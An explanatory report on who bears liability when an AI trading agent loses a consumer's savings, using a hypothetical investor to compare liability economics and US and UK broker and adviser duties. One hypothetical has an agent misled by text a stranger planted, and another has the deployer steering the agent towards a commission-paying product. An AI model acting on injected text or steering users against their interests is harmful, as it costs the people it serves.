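# Who Is Responsible When Consumers Let AI Agents Decide for Them

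## What a consumer hands to an AI agent, and who stands behind it

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model and takes several steps towards a goal without instruction at each one. Consumers can use agents to compare products, shop, pay and invest. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that two US investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, already let customers connect their own agents to carry out trading strategies.

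When people hand their money to a human professional, long-established rules cover most of what the professional owes them. Those rules fit software less well because several companies are involved in each transaction, the user may approve none of the steps, and the software cannot pay for a mistake. So it is unsettled who owes the user care and who pays when an agent makes a mistake.

### What makes software an agent

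A chatbot and an agent can run on the same large language model, the kind of AI model that generates text. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) distinguish a chatbot, which returns text and waits for another prompt, from an agent, which goes on to query databases, call other software and coordinate with other agents. The agent chooses these actions to pursue a goal the user has delegated.

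*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from four UK regulators working together as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), distinguishes agents from AI assistants by their loop of planning and acting. Access to live information is not enough to make an agent, since many assistants can search the web. An agent needs some capacity to plan, tools to act with, and a memory of what it has already done. For a trading agent, the decisive tool is the connection through which it sends orders to a broker.

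A standing order also runs without asking the customer each time. The customer tells the bank to pay a landlord $900 on the first of each month, and the bank's computers do so until the customer cancels. But the customer has made every decision beforehand, and anyone can check a payment against the instruction. An AI agent is given a goal and makes the decisions itself, so there may be no list of correct payments or trades to check against. Mills applies much the same test, under which a genuine agentic system works out its own method, picks its own tools and decides when to consult a person. Many older rules-based workflows are now called agentic too, although they involve little autonomy.

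Lawyers use the word "agent" in an older sense, for a person who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and owes that principal loyalty. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it. A company that advertises "your personal agent" does not take on an agent's legal duties just by using that name.

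### Maya's account

Maya, a hypothetical investor, has $20,000 in a brokerage account. She links another company's AI agent to the account and writes: "Grow this at moderate risk; I need $15,000 for a deposit in eight months." The agent puts $16,000 into stocks from a single sector and leaves $4,000 in cash. Those stocks then lose half their value. Maya has $12,000 left, which is $8,000 less than she started with and $3,000 short of her deposit.

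Her message is ordinary, but its two goals conflict. "Grow this" covers the whole $20,000, yet she needs $15,000 of it for the deposit and can afford to lose only $5,000. With $16,000 in one sector, a fall of more than about 31 per cent in that sector would leave her with less than $15,000. A careful human adviser would probably have asked whether the deposit came first.

Three explanations fit the same facts. In version A, the agent misread her, giving too much weight to growth and too little to the date, and nobody gained from the error. In version B, the company behind the agent had steered it towards a product that pays the company a commission. In version C, a stranger had planted text that misled the agent into making the purchase.

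B and C are both plausible. On B, the DRCF warns that deployers' objectives and partnerships unknown to the user may shape what an agent does. On C, Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Chinese authorities cited such attacks among their reasons for restricting OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in banks and government agencies.

Maya's account statement shows the same purchase, the same fall in price and the same $12,000 in all three versions. To tell them apart, she would need a record of what the agent read and how it ranked the alternatives, but someone else keeps that record.

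### From operator to observer

How much Maya could have done to prevent the loss depends on the role the agent left her. Mills describes five roles for the human, from most to least active. The table's last column applies each role to Maya's savings.

| Role of the user | What the user still does | Mills's example | Maya's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Does the task, with AI as a tool | AI summarises product terms | Maya asks what a sector fund is, then chooses and buys her own investments |
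| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the AI | AI compares savings products while the user refines the search | Maya and the agent draw up a plan, and she rewrites the parts she dislikes |
| Consultant | Gives guidance while the AI leads | AI builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | The agent drafts a portfolio and asks how firm the deposit date is |
| Approver | Signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval | The agent prepares the $16,000 order and waits for her yes |
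| Observer | Sets limits beforehand and monitors the results | AI executes approved actions and logs them | The agent buys, and Maya finds out from the log |

In the invented case, Maya is an observer. As a consultant, she could have clarified her message, and as an approver, she would at least have seen the order. Mills finds that the risks change with the user's role. For an operator, the risk is that the AI's information is inaccurate. A consultant may rely too heavily on recommendations that resemble advice, and an approver depends on permissions and safeguards that somebody set in advance. For an observer, the hard problems are consent, accountability and redress, because the human no longer makes each decision.

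*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines these roles and the control the user keeps at each level. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it hits an obstacle or needs a signature. An observer has only an activity log and an emergency off-switch, which is less control than in Mills's version, where the user also sets boundaries at the start.

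Approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Feng and colleagues point to "rubber stamping", in which a user who has stopped paying attention agrees to whatever appears on screen. An agent that must ask before any consequential step also has to recognise which steps are consequential. An order for 80 per cent of someone's savings seems easy to recognise, but forty small orders that add up to the same position are harder.

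Their main argument is that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They illustrate this by imagining one agent, with the same model, tools and request, at all five levels. This isn't an experiment, but the argument doesn't need one, because even a very capable agent can stop and ask. Somebody therefore chose to let Maya's agent place a $16,000 order without asking her. It may have been the company that offered the agent, through its default settings, or Maya herself, if she switched the approvals off.

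Published scales of autonomy use these words in different ways. The DRCF's scale names the machine's role rather than the person's, so its "operator" is an agent that runs a limited workflow from start to finish, almost the reverse of Mills's human operator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, sets out scales of both kinds and adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In March 2026 the DRCF still placed most working systems in the lower half of its scale. In July, Mills expected consumers to become observers only in rare cases, though one in five UK adults in the review's survey said they would use AI that acts alone within goals they had set.

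### The parties to one trade

Four parties stand behind Maya's purchase, and each of them sees a different part of it.

The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. Its training and testing influence how the agent interprets a phrase like "moderate risk", but it may know nothing about Maya, her balance or her deadline.

The deployer is the company that offers the agent to consumers under its own name. In Maya's case, it is the outside company whose agent she linked. The deployer may also be the developer. It decides which tools and sources the agent can use and when the agent must stop for approval. It can log Maya's message and the agent's steps, and it knows about any commission. If it buys the model from another company, it may know little about the model. Many of the firms that responded to Mills said they had limited insight into, or control over, the models they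 depend on.

The platform is the broker, bank, card issuer or shop through which the agent acts. Maya's broker holds the money, sees every order and can refuse one. It does not see the sentence about the deposit, which Maya wrote to somebody else, and it may not even know that software is placing the orders. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that an agent typically presents the credentials its user shared with it, so it appears to the platform as the user. The platform then has no way to refuse a request that goes beyond what the user delegated. Mills adds that the UK has no registry of companies that operate agents and no requirement to verify an agent's identity. A broker that builds an official connection for outside agents can at least tell an agent's order from a customer's.

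Maya is the retail user, a private person who uses the agent for her own affairs. She controls the wording of her request, the amount in the account and whatever settings the deployer offers, and she can disconnect the agent. She normally cannot see which investments the agent considered and rejected, or the reasoning behind its choice.

The deployer and the broker could both have stopped the order. The deployer had the information that showed it was a bad one, but the broker had no way of knowing about the deposit. Mills expects consumers to have trouble working out which of these companies is responsible when something goes wrong.

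### Care, loyalty and fault

A duty of care is a legal duty to act with the competence and diligence that the situation calls for, and negligence is a breach of that duty that causes harm. To win a negligence claim, Maya would have to show that a particular company owed her this duty and that its breach caused her loss. Version A is the natural case for such a claim, but a misreading does not by itself prove carelessness, because a company can test an agent thoroughly and the agent can still misread an unusual sentence.

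A duty of loyalty is a legal duty to put the client's interests ahead of one's own. A fiduciary is a person or firm that owes a client both care and loyalty because the client has entrusted it with their affairs. Version B is about loyalty, because the deployer might have built the agent with great skill and still have turned it against Maya. A breach of loyalty does not require a loss. In an example from Genasci Smith and colleagues, a lawyer who trades shares on a client's information breaches the duty whether or not the client suffers harm.

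Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The law firm Pinsent Masons says it might apply to AI, for example under product liability rules. Maya would not have to prove what the developer or deployer should have done differently, which is hard for an outsider to know. She would still have to show that the agent caused her loss.

Pure economic loss is financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. Maya's $8,000 loss is of this kind, and courts are generally less willing to award damages for it in negligence cases than for a broken leg or a burnt kitchen.

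In Version C, the stranger is the obvious wrongdoer, but Maya will probably never find them. Any practical claim would have to be against a company that failed to guard the agent, and would depend on how much protection that company owed her.

### Why the software cannot pay

Maya cannot sue the agent because software lacks legal personality, the status that lets a person or a company hold rights and duties and answer in court. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that an AI agent has no assets to pay a judgment.

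This also generally rules out vicarious liability for what an AI tool does. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong that its employee committed. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, a law firm's commentary on English law, explains that an AI tool cannot itself be liable, so there is no liability to pass up to the firm that uses it. The firm may still be liable for an employee who used the tool negligently. Some duties are also non-delegable, which means that a firm remains liable for their performance whatever tool it hands the work to.

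Maya therefore has to show that a person or a company was at fault or is liable on some other ground. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. A team of lawyers drafted the statement, and it does not bind the courts. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, its central conclusion is that existing doctrines such as contract and negligence are generally flexible enough for disputes over AI.

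The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is less sure that this will last. Its *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses whether AI systems should one day have legal personality. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern about "liability gaps", cases in which no person or company is liable for what an AI system did. The Commission thought that current systems might not be advanced enough to justify giving them legal personality.

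Giving software legal personality could let the company that deploys an AI agent shift blame to the agent. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) imagines a law firm telling a client that the AI system, not the firm, was at fault for a faulty contract. The deployer in Maya's case could say the same. If she then won a judgment against the agent, she would have nothing to collect unless someone had been required to back it with money or insurance.

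### Two questions about $8,000

The loss can stay with Maya, who chose the agent and wrote the message, or all or part of it can move to the deployer, the developer or the broker. The right choice may differ across the three versions. $8,000 may not be the right sum either, since a sensible portfolio might also have lost something in those months. The choice also affects how people and firms behave. Mills expects a regulated firm that cannot tell who pays for an outside agent's errors to ask the customer to confirm every step, and the customer then loses most of the benefit of delegating.

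A notice on the day Maya linked the account could have warned her that agents make mistakes, that this one earns commissions, or that outsiders can mislead it, but it could not have described an order that did not yet exist. A notice at purchase could have described the order, but only if the agent had waited for her to read it. Genasci Smith and colleagues hold that disclosure works only for a consumer who has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if the terms are bad.

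## What the economics of liability says about who should bear a loss

Economists study liability mainly for its effect on what people do before anything goes wrong. They usually aim to minimise the sum of accident losses and the money and effort people spend on avoiding accidents. Some precautions cost more than the losses they prevent, so the best outcome still includes some accidents. Most of the models below leave out the question of whether it is fair for a particular person to pay.

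### The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider

In January 1944 six barges broke loose in New York harbour, shortly after two men from a tug had readjusted their mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's owner sued. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under the Hand formula, leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than PL.

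Hand applied the formula to the victim's own care. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and it divided the loss from the sinking equally among the owner, the tug company and the company that had chartered the tug. The owner bore none of the damage from the collision, because an attendant could not have prevented it. To divide the $8,000 that Maya's agent lost, a court could likewise ask which part each party could have avoided.

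Under the formula, the court must do the arithmetic. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, give it a simpler task. The court decides only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. This party, called the cheapest cost avoider, pays for the accident whether or not it was careless, and decides for itself which precautions are worth paying for.

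In one of their examples, an injurer can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim can prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule that a careless victim recovers nothing, the injurer has no reason to spend the $5, because the victim will either spend the $50 or lose in court. The accident does not happen, but preventing it costs $45 more than necessary. A company could likewise leave out an inexpensive safeguard if the law expected users to check every trade.

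The idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either party can prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the theory. When precautions only reduce the chance of a loss, as many do, it can be best for several parties to take some care.

### Care and activity

In the one-sided case, only the injurer can affect the risk. Shavell writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h for the harm. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, so it chooses that level. Under a negligence rule, if the court sets the standard at that level, the injurer meets it, because spending less makes it liable for the full harm and spending more brings it no benefit. The two rules then produce the same care.

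In the two-sided case, the victim's care also matters. Strict liability alone then fails, because a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to be careful. Adding a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a careless victim, restores that incentive. A negligence rule also works, because the victim bears the loss whenever the injurer has been careful.

Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much of a risky activity people do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of taxis. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. Fares therefore leave out that cost, so people take too many taxis and more pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, fares include the expected cost of accidents and demand falls. For a trading agent, the activity could be the number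 of orders it places or the amount of money it manages. A deployer that is liable only for carelessness can expand both without paying for the errors that remain after careful testing.

Users also choose an activity level, as Maya did when she decided how much money to hand over. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to choose the right activity level, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when it matters more to restrain the injurer's activity, and negligence is better when it matters more to restrain the victim's.

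### A worked example

The figures here are invented. Each year an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making an error that costs its user $8,000, so the expected loss is $80 per account. Three precautions are available.

| Precaution | Yearly cost per account | Chance of loss afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform checks for unusual orders | $2 | 0.4% | $48 | $46 |
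| Developer fixes the agent | $5 | 0.5% | $40 | $35 |
| User monitors the agent | $250 of time | 0.7% | $24 | −$226 |

The check and the fix each cost less than the losses they prevent. Monitoring costs more than it saves, and would even if it removed the risk entirely, because that would save only $80. Under the Hand formula, a user who doesn't monitor the agent is therefore not negligent. If only one party could act, it should be the platform.

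But the platform and the developer can both act, and their savings don't simply add up, because $48 plus $40 is more than the $80 at stake. Once the check is in place, $32 of expected loss remains. If the fix halves that, it saves another $16 for $5, and the yearly total of precautions and expected losses is $23, compared with $34 for the check alone. If the fix only catches errors that the check already catches, the $5 is wasted. The fix has to remove about a sixth of the remaining expected loss to be worth its cost.

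If the platform had to pay for every loss, it would run the check, but the developer still might not make the fix. The platform would have to pay the developer for the fix or insist on it, and when a user links an outside company's agent to a brokerage account, the broker may have no contract with the developer.

The answer changes if the risk comes entirely from a deadline that only the user knows. The platform and the developer can do little, because an order that is reckless for someone who needs the money in eight months may be tolerable for someone saving for thirty years. Suppose that the check and the fix each reduce the chance of loss only to 0.9 per cent, which saves $8. Telling the agent the date takes the user a minute, worth perhaps $1, and reduces the chance to 0.2 per cent, which saves $64. The user is now the cheapest cost avoider for that step, although monitoring the agent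 is still far too expensive.

Maya had already said when she would need the money, so the deployer could have acted on that date. Even if she hadn't, the deployer could have asked every new user for it. Many users won't realise that the date matters, but a company that sells trading software should. Calabresi and Hirschoff say that when one party is better at judging the risk and another is better at acting on it, the court has to weigh their advantages against each other.

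*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that act through users' accounts, similarly divides responsibility by task. It would hold the agent's provider responsible for actions the user did not authorise and for missing logs, the platform for negligent security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper presents this as a principle suggested by its model, which does not yield a unique liability rule.

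The cost to society may also be less than Maya's $8,000 loss. The value of a sunken barge is gone, but whoever sold Maya the shares before they fell avoided the loss she suffered. If the cost to society is lower, a rule that aimed only to minimise total costs would justify less spending on prevention than the table does.

### Care that courts cannot observe

A negligence standard can cover only the care that a court can observe. Shavell's example of care that a court can't observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an AI agent, an example might be how thoroughly the developer tested it on ambiguous requests. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do that testing, because the developer pays for the agent's errors whether or not it was careful. When courts can observe care but often misjudge it, firms tend to take too much care, to protect themselves against a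 mistaken finding of negligence. For example, a deployer might ask users to confirm every order.

The company being sued often controls the evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026), which proposes a fault-based framework for harm involving AI agents, argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

This matters most in version B of Maya's case, where the deployer steered her towards a product that paid it a commission. If only one in four such users discovered the steering and won $8,000, the deployer would expect to pay $2,000 per victim. Shavell proposes dividing the harm by the chance of being held liable, which gives damages of $32,000. Even that would not help if suing cost more than the user could win. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to administer for every dollar that victims receive.

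### Firms that cannot pay

An agent can make the same mistake in many accounts at once. If a deployer with $1 million in assets loses $8,000 for each of 1,000 users, it has caused $8 million of harm but can pay only $1 million. It will weigh its precautions against the $1 million it could lose rather than the full harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a related problem, in which a deployer bears only a fraction of the social cost of its agents' failures. The smaller the fraction, the less the deployer spends on verifying the agents' work, and as the fraction approaches zero, so does the spending.

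When firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause, a platform could cover the shortfall. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, model a platform that connects users with both safe and harmful firms. Platform liability is unnecessary if the firms can pay in full. Otherwise, it gives the platform a reason to raise its charges, which may drive harmful firms away, or to detect and block them. The best amount of liability may still be less than the full shortfall, because too much may lead the platform to spend more on auditing than the auditing is worth.

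The model fits a broker that approves outside agents before they connect, but it fits poorly where an agent logs in as the user. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that economics does not justify a broad shield from liability for platforms, partly because they can now monitor automatically and partly because they have financial incentives to tolerate bad actors.

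### Users who take more risk

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. It is unusually strong in investing, because the user keeps the gains. Suppose an agent can place a bet that is equally likely to win or lose $8,000. The bet is worth nothing on average, but if the deployer refunds all losses, it is worth an average of $4,000 to the user, who then has an incentive to tell the agent to place as many such bets as possible.

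A workable rule would therefore have to compensate users for the agent's errors without refunding every market loss. If a sensible portfolio would have lost Maya $500 over the same months, the error cost her $7,500. That calculation depends on what counts as sensible, which the parties will dispute.

Liability insurance can make companies less careful too. Shavell finds that if insurers can observe how careful a firm is, they can charge careless firms more, which preserves the incentive to take care. If they cannot, firms tend to buy only partial cover, and the risk they keep gives them some reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that moral hazard is typically greater in insurance against harming others than in insurance against one's own accidents, because people who insure themselves still want to avoid the pain and inconvenience of an accident.

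### Several parties sharing one loss

Splitting a loss can weaken everyone's incentive to prevent it, even if the split seems fair. Suppose the platform's check cost $30 instead of $2. The check would still be worthwhile because it avoids $48 of expected loss. But a platform that paid only half of each loss would save just $24 by checking, so it would skip the check. Shavell shows that a negligence rule avoids this problem when the parties act independently, because a party that is careless when everyone else has been careful faces the whole loss.

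*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework to agents and concludes that any party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention. It objects that the person who approves an agent's last step faces liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error does not.

One party's precautions can also affect how careful another party is. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional who relies on an AI system when making decisions for clients and can check its output at a cost. Making the professional liable is desirable only if it leads the professional to check. Once the system is accurate enough not to need checking, liability should move to the developer. But an improvement in accuracy can do harm if it leads the professional to stop checking while checks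 are still worthwhile. A deployer that builds its agent on another company's model is in much the same position as the professional.

### Higher prices and withdrawn services

A company that has to pay for losses will charge its customers for them. In the worked example, strict liability with both precautions in place would add about $23 a year to the price of an account. In Shavell's theory, this increase is useful because people who value the service at less than its full cost will stop using it.

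Liability rules can affect which system a manufacturer sells, and whether it sells one at all. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) gives a numerical example of a manufacturer choosing between a less and a more autonomous system, where greater autonomy is better for society. With no liability, it earns 11 from the first and 7 from the second, so it sells the less autonomous one. Under strict liability, it earns −1 and 1, so it switches to the more autonomous one. It can then earn 2 by raising the price, even though it loses the quarter of customers who do not account for their own inattention. If development cost slightly more, it might not offer the system at all.

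Liability can also raise prices without improving safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one case in which making the supplier of an AI model liable leaves safety spending unchanged, and the supplier charges higher fees to the firms that build on its model.

### Whether contracts would reach the same result

If users could see each agent's risk, the market could give deployers much of the incentive to take precautions that liability would otherwise provide. In the worked example, suppose one deployer pays for both precautions and charges $7 more than a rival that pays for neither. Its users face $16 of expected loss instead of $80, so an informed buyer would choose it and the rival would have to improve.

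Shavell uses restaurants to explain why this fails when customers cannot compare sellers. Diners may know how common food poisoning is in general, but if they cannot tell which kitchens are clean, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. The safer deployer would have the same problem, because users would see two similar agents, one of them $7 cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a "lemons market" for agents' work, in which buyers cannot tell good work from bad and the bad drives out the good.

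A guarantee could solve this, because a company that promises to refund errors has a reason to prevent them. But users have to be willing to pay for the guarantee, which would cost $23 with both precautions in place. A user who believes that any agent has only a 0.1 per cent chance of making the error will value protection at $8 and turn it down, even if the true expected loss without it is $80.

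*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) reaches a related result for AI systems that harm third parties. If users judge a system's accuracy correctly, making them fully liable is best, because they will pay less for an inaccurate system and the manufacturer will respond. If they overestimate its accuracy, the manufacturer can profit from the mistake, and shifting some liability to the manufacturer can help.

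Bargaining also requires a contract between the right parties. A deployer and a developer can agree on how to share losses, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that their agreement does not allocate anything to the person harmed. Maya can accept or reject the deployer's terms, and she is unlikely to negotiate with the developer.

Users who read a warning that "AI agents can make mistakes" learn about the average risk but not which agent is safer, so a careful deployer still gains no customers from its care. Shavell concludes that when customers know only the average risk, courts should not let sellers escape liability by arguing that the customer accepted that risk.

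## What the law requires of human brokers and advisers

If a person had picked the stocks that lost half their value in Maya's account, that person's duties to her would depend on the job they had taken on. A broker who only placed an order she had chosen would owe her little, while an adviser she paid to manage the account would owe her care and loyalty. Several other standards lie between these two. The comparison below uses the facts of version A, in which the professional read Maya's message, misunderstood it and gained nothing from the mistake.

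### Orders the customer has chosen

In execution-only dealing, the customer decides what to buy and the broker carries out the order. A US broker must follow the instruction, seek the best terms reasonably available and deal fairly, but it does not have to judge whether the purchase is wise. If Maya had picked the stocks herself and phoned in the order, she would have no claim for the loss.

When customers make their own trading decisions, a broker ordinarily has no continuing duty to monitor the account or advise on it, even if the customer relies heavily on the broker. Henryk de Kwiatkowski lost hundreds of millions of dollars betting on currencies through the broker Bear Stearns, and a jury awarded him $111.5 million for the firm's negligence. The Second Circuit reversed the award in 2002 because he had made his own trading decisions and the firm had no such duty to him. The court allowed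 for exceptions, such as a customer so inexperienced that the broker in effect controls the account.

Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) and the UK rules derived from it, a firm that sells a complex product without advice must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience of that type of product. If the product seems inappropriate, or the customer won't answer, the firm must give a warning, but the customer can usually go ahead anyway. This appropriateness test does not cover the customer's goals or how much they can afford to lose.

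Ordinary listed shares count as non-complex. A firm can skip the test for them if the customer asked for the trade and the firm has explained that it is not checking. Maya's purchase would go through without questions. If she had bought a complex derivative, the firm would have asked whether she understood derivatives, but not about the deposit.

### Suitability

A US broker takes on more responsibility once it recommends something. The older standard is in FINRA's *2111. Suitability*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the industry body that oversees US brokers, and its rule has three parts:

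- **Reasonable basis:** after reasonable research, the broker must have grounds to believe that the recommendation suits at least some investors.
- **Customer-specific:** it must suit this customer, given their finances, goals, tolerance for risk, need for ready cash and time horizon.
- **Quantitative:** a series of recommended trades must not be excessive for the customer, even if each trade looks reasonable alone.

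A broker could defend Maya's stocks as suitable for some investors, but not for her, because she had given a date for the deposit and the broker still put most of her money into one sector. In its guidance on the rule, FINRA says that when a customer's objectives appear inconsistent, the firm should clarify what the customer wants and, if necessary, decide how to handle the conflict. Asking the customer is usually enough diligence. A broker who read "Grow this" next to "I need $15,000" and asked nothing would have trouble defending the recommendation.

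The quantitative part would help her less because it concerns excessive trading. Its warning signs, such as a high turnover rate, measure how often an account trades and how much that costs, so they might not reveal that forty small purchases had left her with too much in one sector.

### Regulation Best Interest

Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a rule from the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has replaced Rule 2111 for brokers' recommendations to people who use them mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to other customers, such as companies and charities.

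Under the newer rule, a broker must act in the customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation, without putting its own interest first. eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, the text in the federal government's online code, lists four obligations that together satisfy this standard:

- **Disclosure:** the broker must tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, about fees, limits on its services and conflicts of interest.
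- **Care:** it must understand the risks, rewards and costs, and reasonably believe that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest.
- **Conflicts:** it must have policies to disclose or eliminate conflicts, reduce incentives that could bias its staff, and end sales contests tied to particular securities over a limited period.
- **Compliance:** it must have and enforce written policies for following the whole rule.

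The care obligation keeps the three parts of suitability and also bars the broker from putting its own interest first. The result for version A is much the same, because the customer's profile again includes the time horizon and the need for cash.

Compliance with the rule depends on what the broker knew at the time of the recommendation, so the later fall in the stocks does not prove a breach. The broker also has no general duty to monitor the investment afterwards. If it has agreed to monitor the account, however, the SEC treats its silence as a recommendation to hold.

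A breach of Regulation Best Interest does not in itself give the customer a right to sue. Customers usually bring claims against brokers in FINRA arbitration, on grounds such as negligence or breach of contract. They can use the rule as evidence of what a careful broker would have done.

### The fiduciary duty of investment advisers

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Its leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm in that case sold a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers for $18 a year each. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them, waited a few days for the price to rise, and sold at a profit. It did not tell its subscribers about these trades.

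The lower courts refused to order the firm to disclose its trading, because the SEC had not shown that the firm intended to harm clients or that any client had lost money. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to show either. Congress had meant "to eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might bias an adviser, even unconsciously.

Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must adopt the client's goals as its own. For a retail client, the duty of care starts with reasonable questions about the client's finances, experience and goals. The adviser must then reasonably believe that its advice serves those goals, and must investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on inaccurate or incomplete information. It does not have to recommend the cheapest product, but it must have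 reasons for recommending a more expensive one.

Advisers may also have to monitor a client's investments, which is the main practical difference from a broker's duty. This duty is extensive for an adviser who charges a yearly percentage to manage a portfolio, but an adviser who charges a one-off fee for a financial plan probably doesn't have it. Leveraged funds, for example, are designed for short-term trading, and the SEC says an adviser would have to monitor them daily if they suited a retail client at all.

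A human adviser managing Maya's account would probably have breached the duty of care by buying the stocks. Then ignoring the falling price would be a further breach. An adviser watching a gradual decline could have sold while the account still covered the deposit.

The duty of loyalty matters more in version B, where the deployer earns a commission. An adviser must eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Disclosing that it "may" receive commissions is inadequate if it already does. Even if the client consents to the commission, the adviser still owes her a duty of care and must choose investments that serve her.

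The SEC can act against an adviser for simple negligence, but the Act gives clients only limited remedies. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can use the Act to cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover what they paid the adviser, but not to claim damages. Maya would need a claim under state law, such as negligence or breach of fiduciary duty, to recover her $8,000.

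### The UK Consumer Duty

The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover product design, value for money, clear communication and customer support.

The Duty covers any FCA-regulated firm that can materially influence what happens to a retail customer, even if the firm has made no recommendation and has no contract with the customer. But it does not make every firm a fiduciary, and a customer's loss is not a breach if it came from a risk that the firm reasonably believed the customer had understood and accepted.

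A UK manager who had read Maya's message could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The manager would also have broken the UK's suitability rules, which cover portfolio management as well as advice. A UK broker that saw only an order for ordinary shares would have a much better defence. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to compensate them.

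### Discretion counts for more than reliance

The table assumes that the professional in each row had Maya's message, except where she chose the investment herself.

| Standard | What triggers it | Version A with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-only | The customer chooses the investment | No breach |
| Appropriateness (EU and UK) | The customer buys a complex product without advice | No test for ordinary shares |
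| Suitability (FINRA) | A broker recommends something to a customer outside Regulation Best Interest | Probable breach, if the rule covered her |
| Regulation Best Interest | A broker recommends something to a retail customer | Probable breach when it recommended the stocks |
| Advisers Act | A person gives investment advice as a business, for compensation | Probable breach at purchase, and perhaps later |
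| Consumer Duty (UK) | A regulated firm materially influences a retail customer's outcome | Probable breach |

In general, duties grow as the professional takes over more of the decision. In the US, discretion, the power to trade without asking the client each time, can turn a broker into an investment adviser. Brokers avoid the Advisers Act only if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and they receive no special compensation for it. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding the Solely Incidental Prong of the Broker-Dealer Exclusion* (2019) explains how discretion affects this exemption. According to a summary from the broker Interactive Brokers, a firm with unlimited discretion is making investment decisions, which goes beyond incidental advice.

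ThinkAdvisor's *SEC's 'Solely Incidental' Broker-Dealer Exclusion* (2019) reports that temporary or limited discretion need not have this effect. The SEC's examples include buying a type of security within specific limits that the customer has set.

A customer's reliance on a broker affects the broker's duties less than the broker's discretion over the account does. US law mostly recognises reliance through something definite, such as a recommendation or an agreement to manage the account, so a customer who depends on a broker in practice may still get only the protection given to execution-only customers. The UK's Consumer Duty is broader and can apply when a firm influences customers through the design of its app without advising them.

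### When software makes the choice

In its explanation of Rule 2111, FINRA calls a recommendation the "triggering event" for the rule, but it has no fixed definition of one. In guidance from 2011, it said that the more closely a communication is tailored to the customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation, whether a person or a computer program initiated it. General education and interactive planning tools fall outside Rule 2111 unless they recommend particular securities. An app could therefore explain to Maya why people with short deadlines hold cash without triggering the rule, but if it told her to buy a particular stock, it would probably be making a recommendation.

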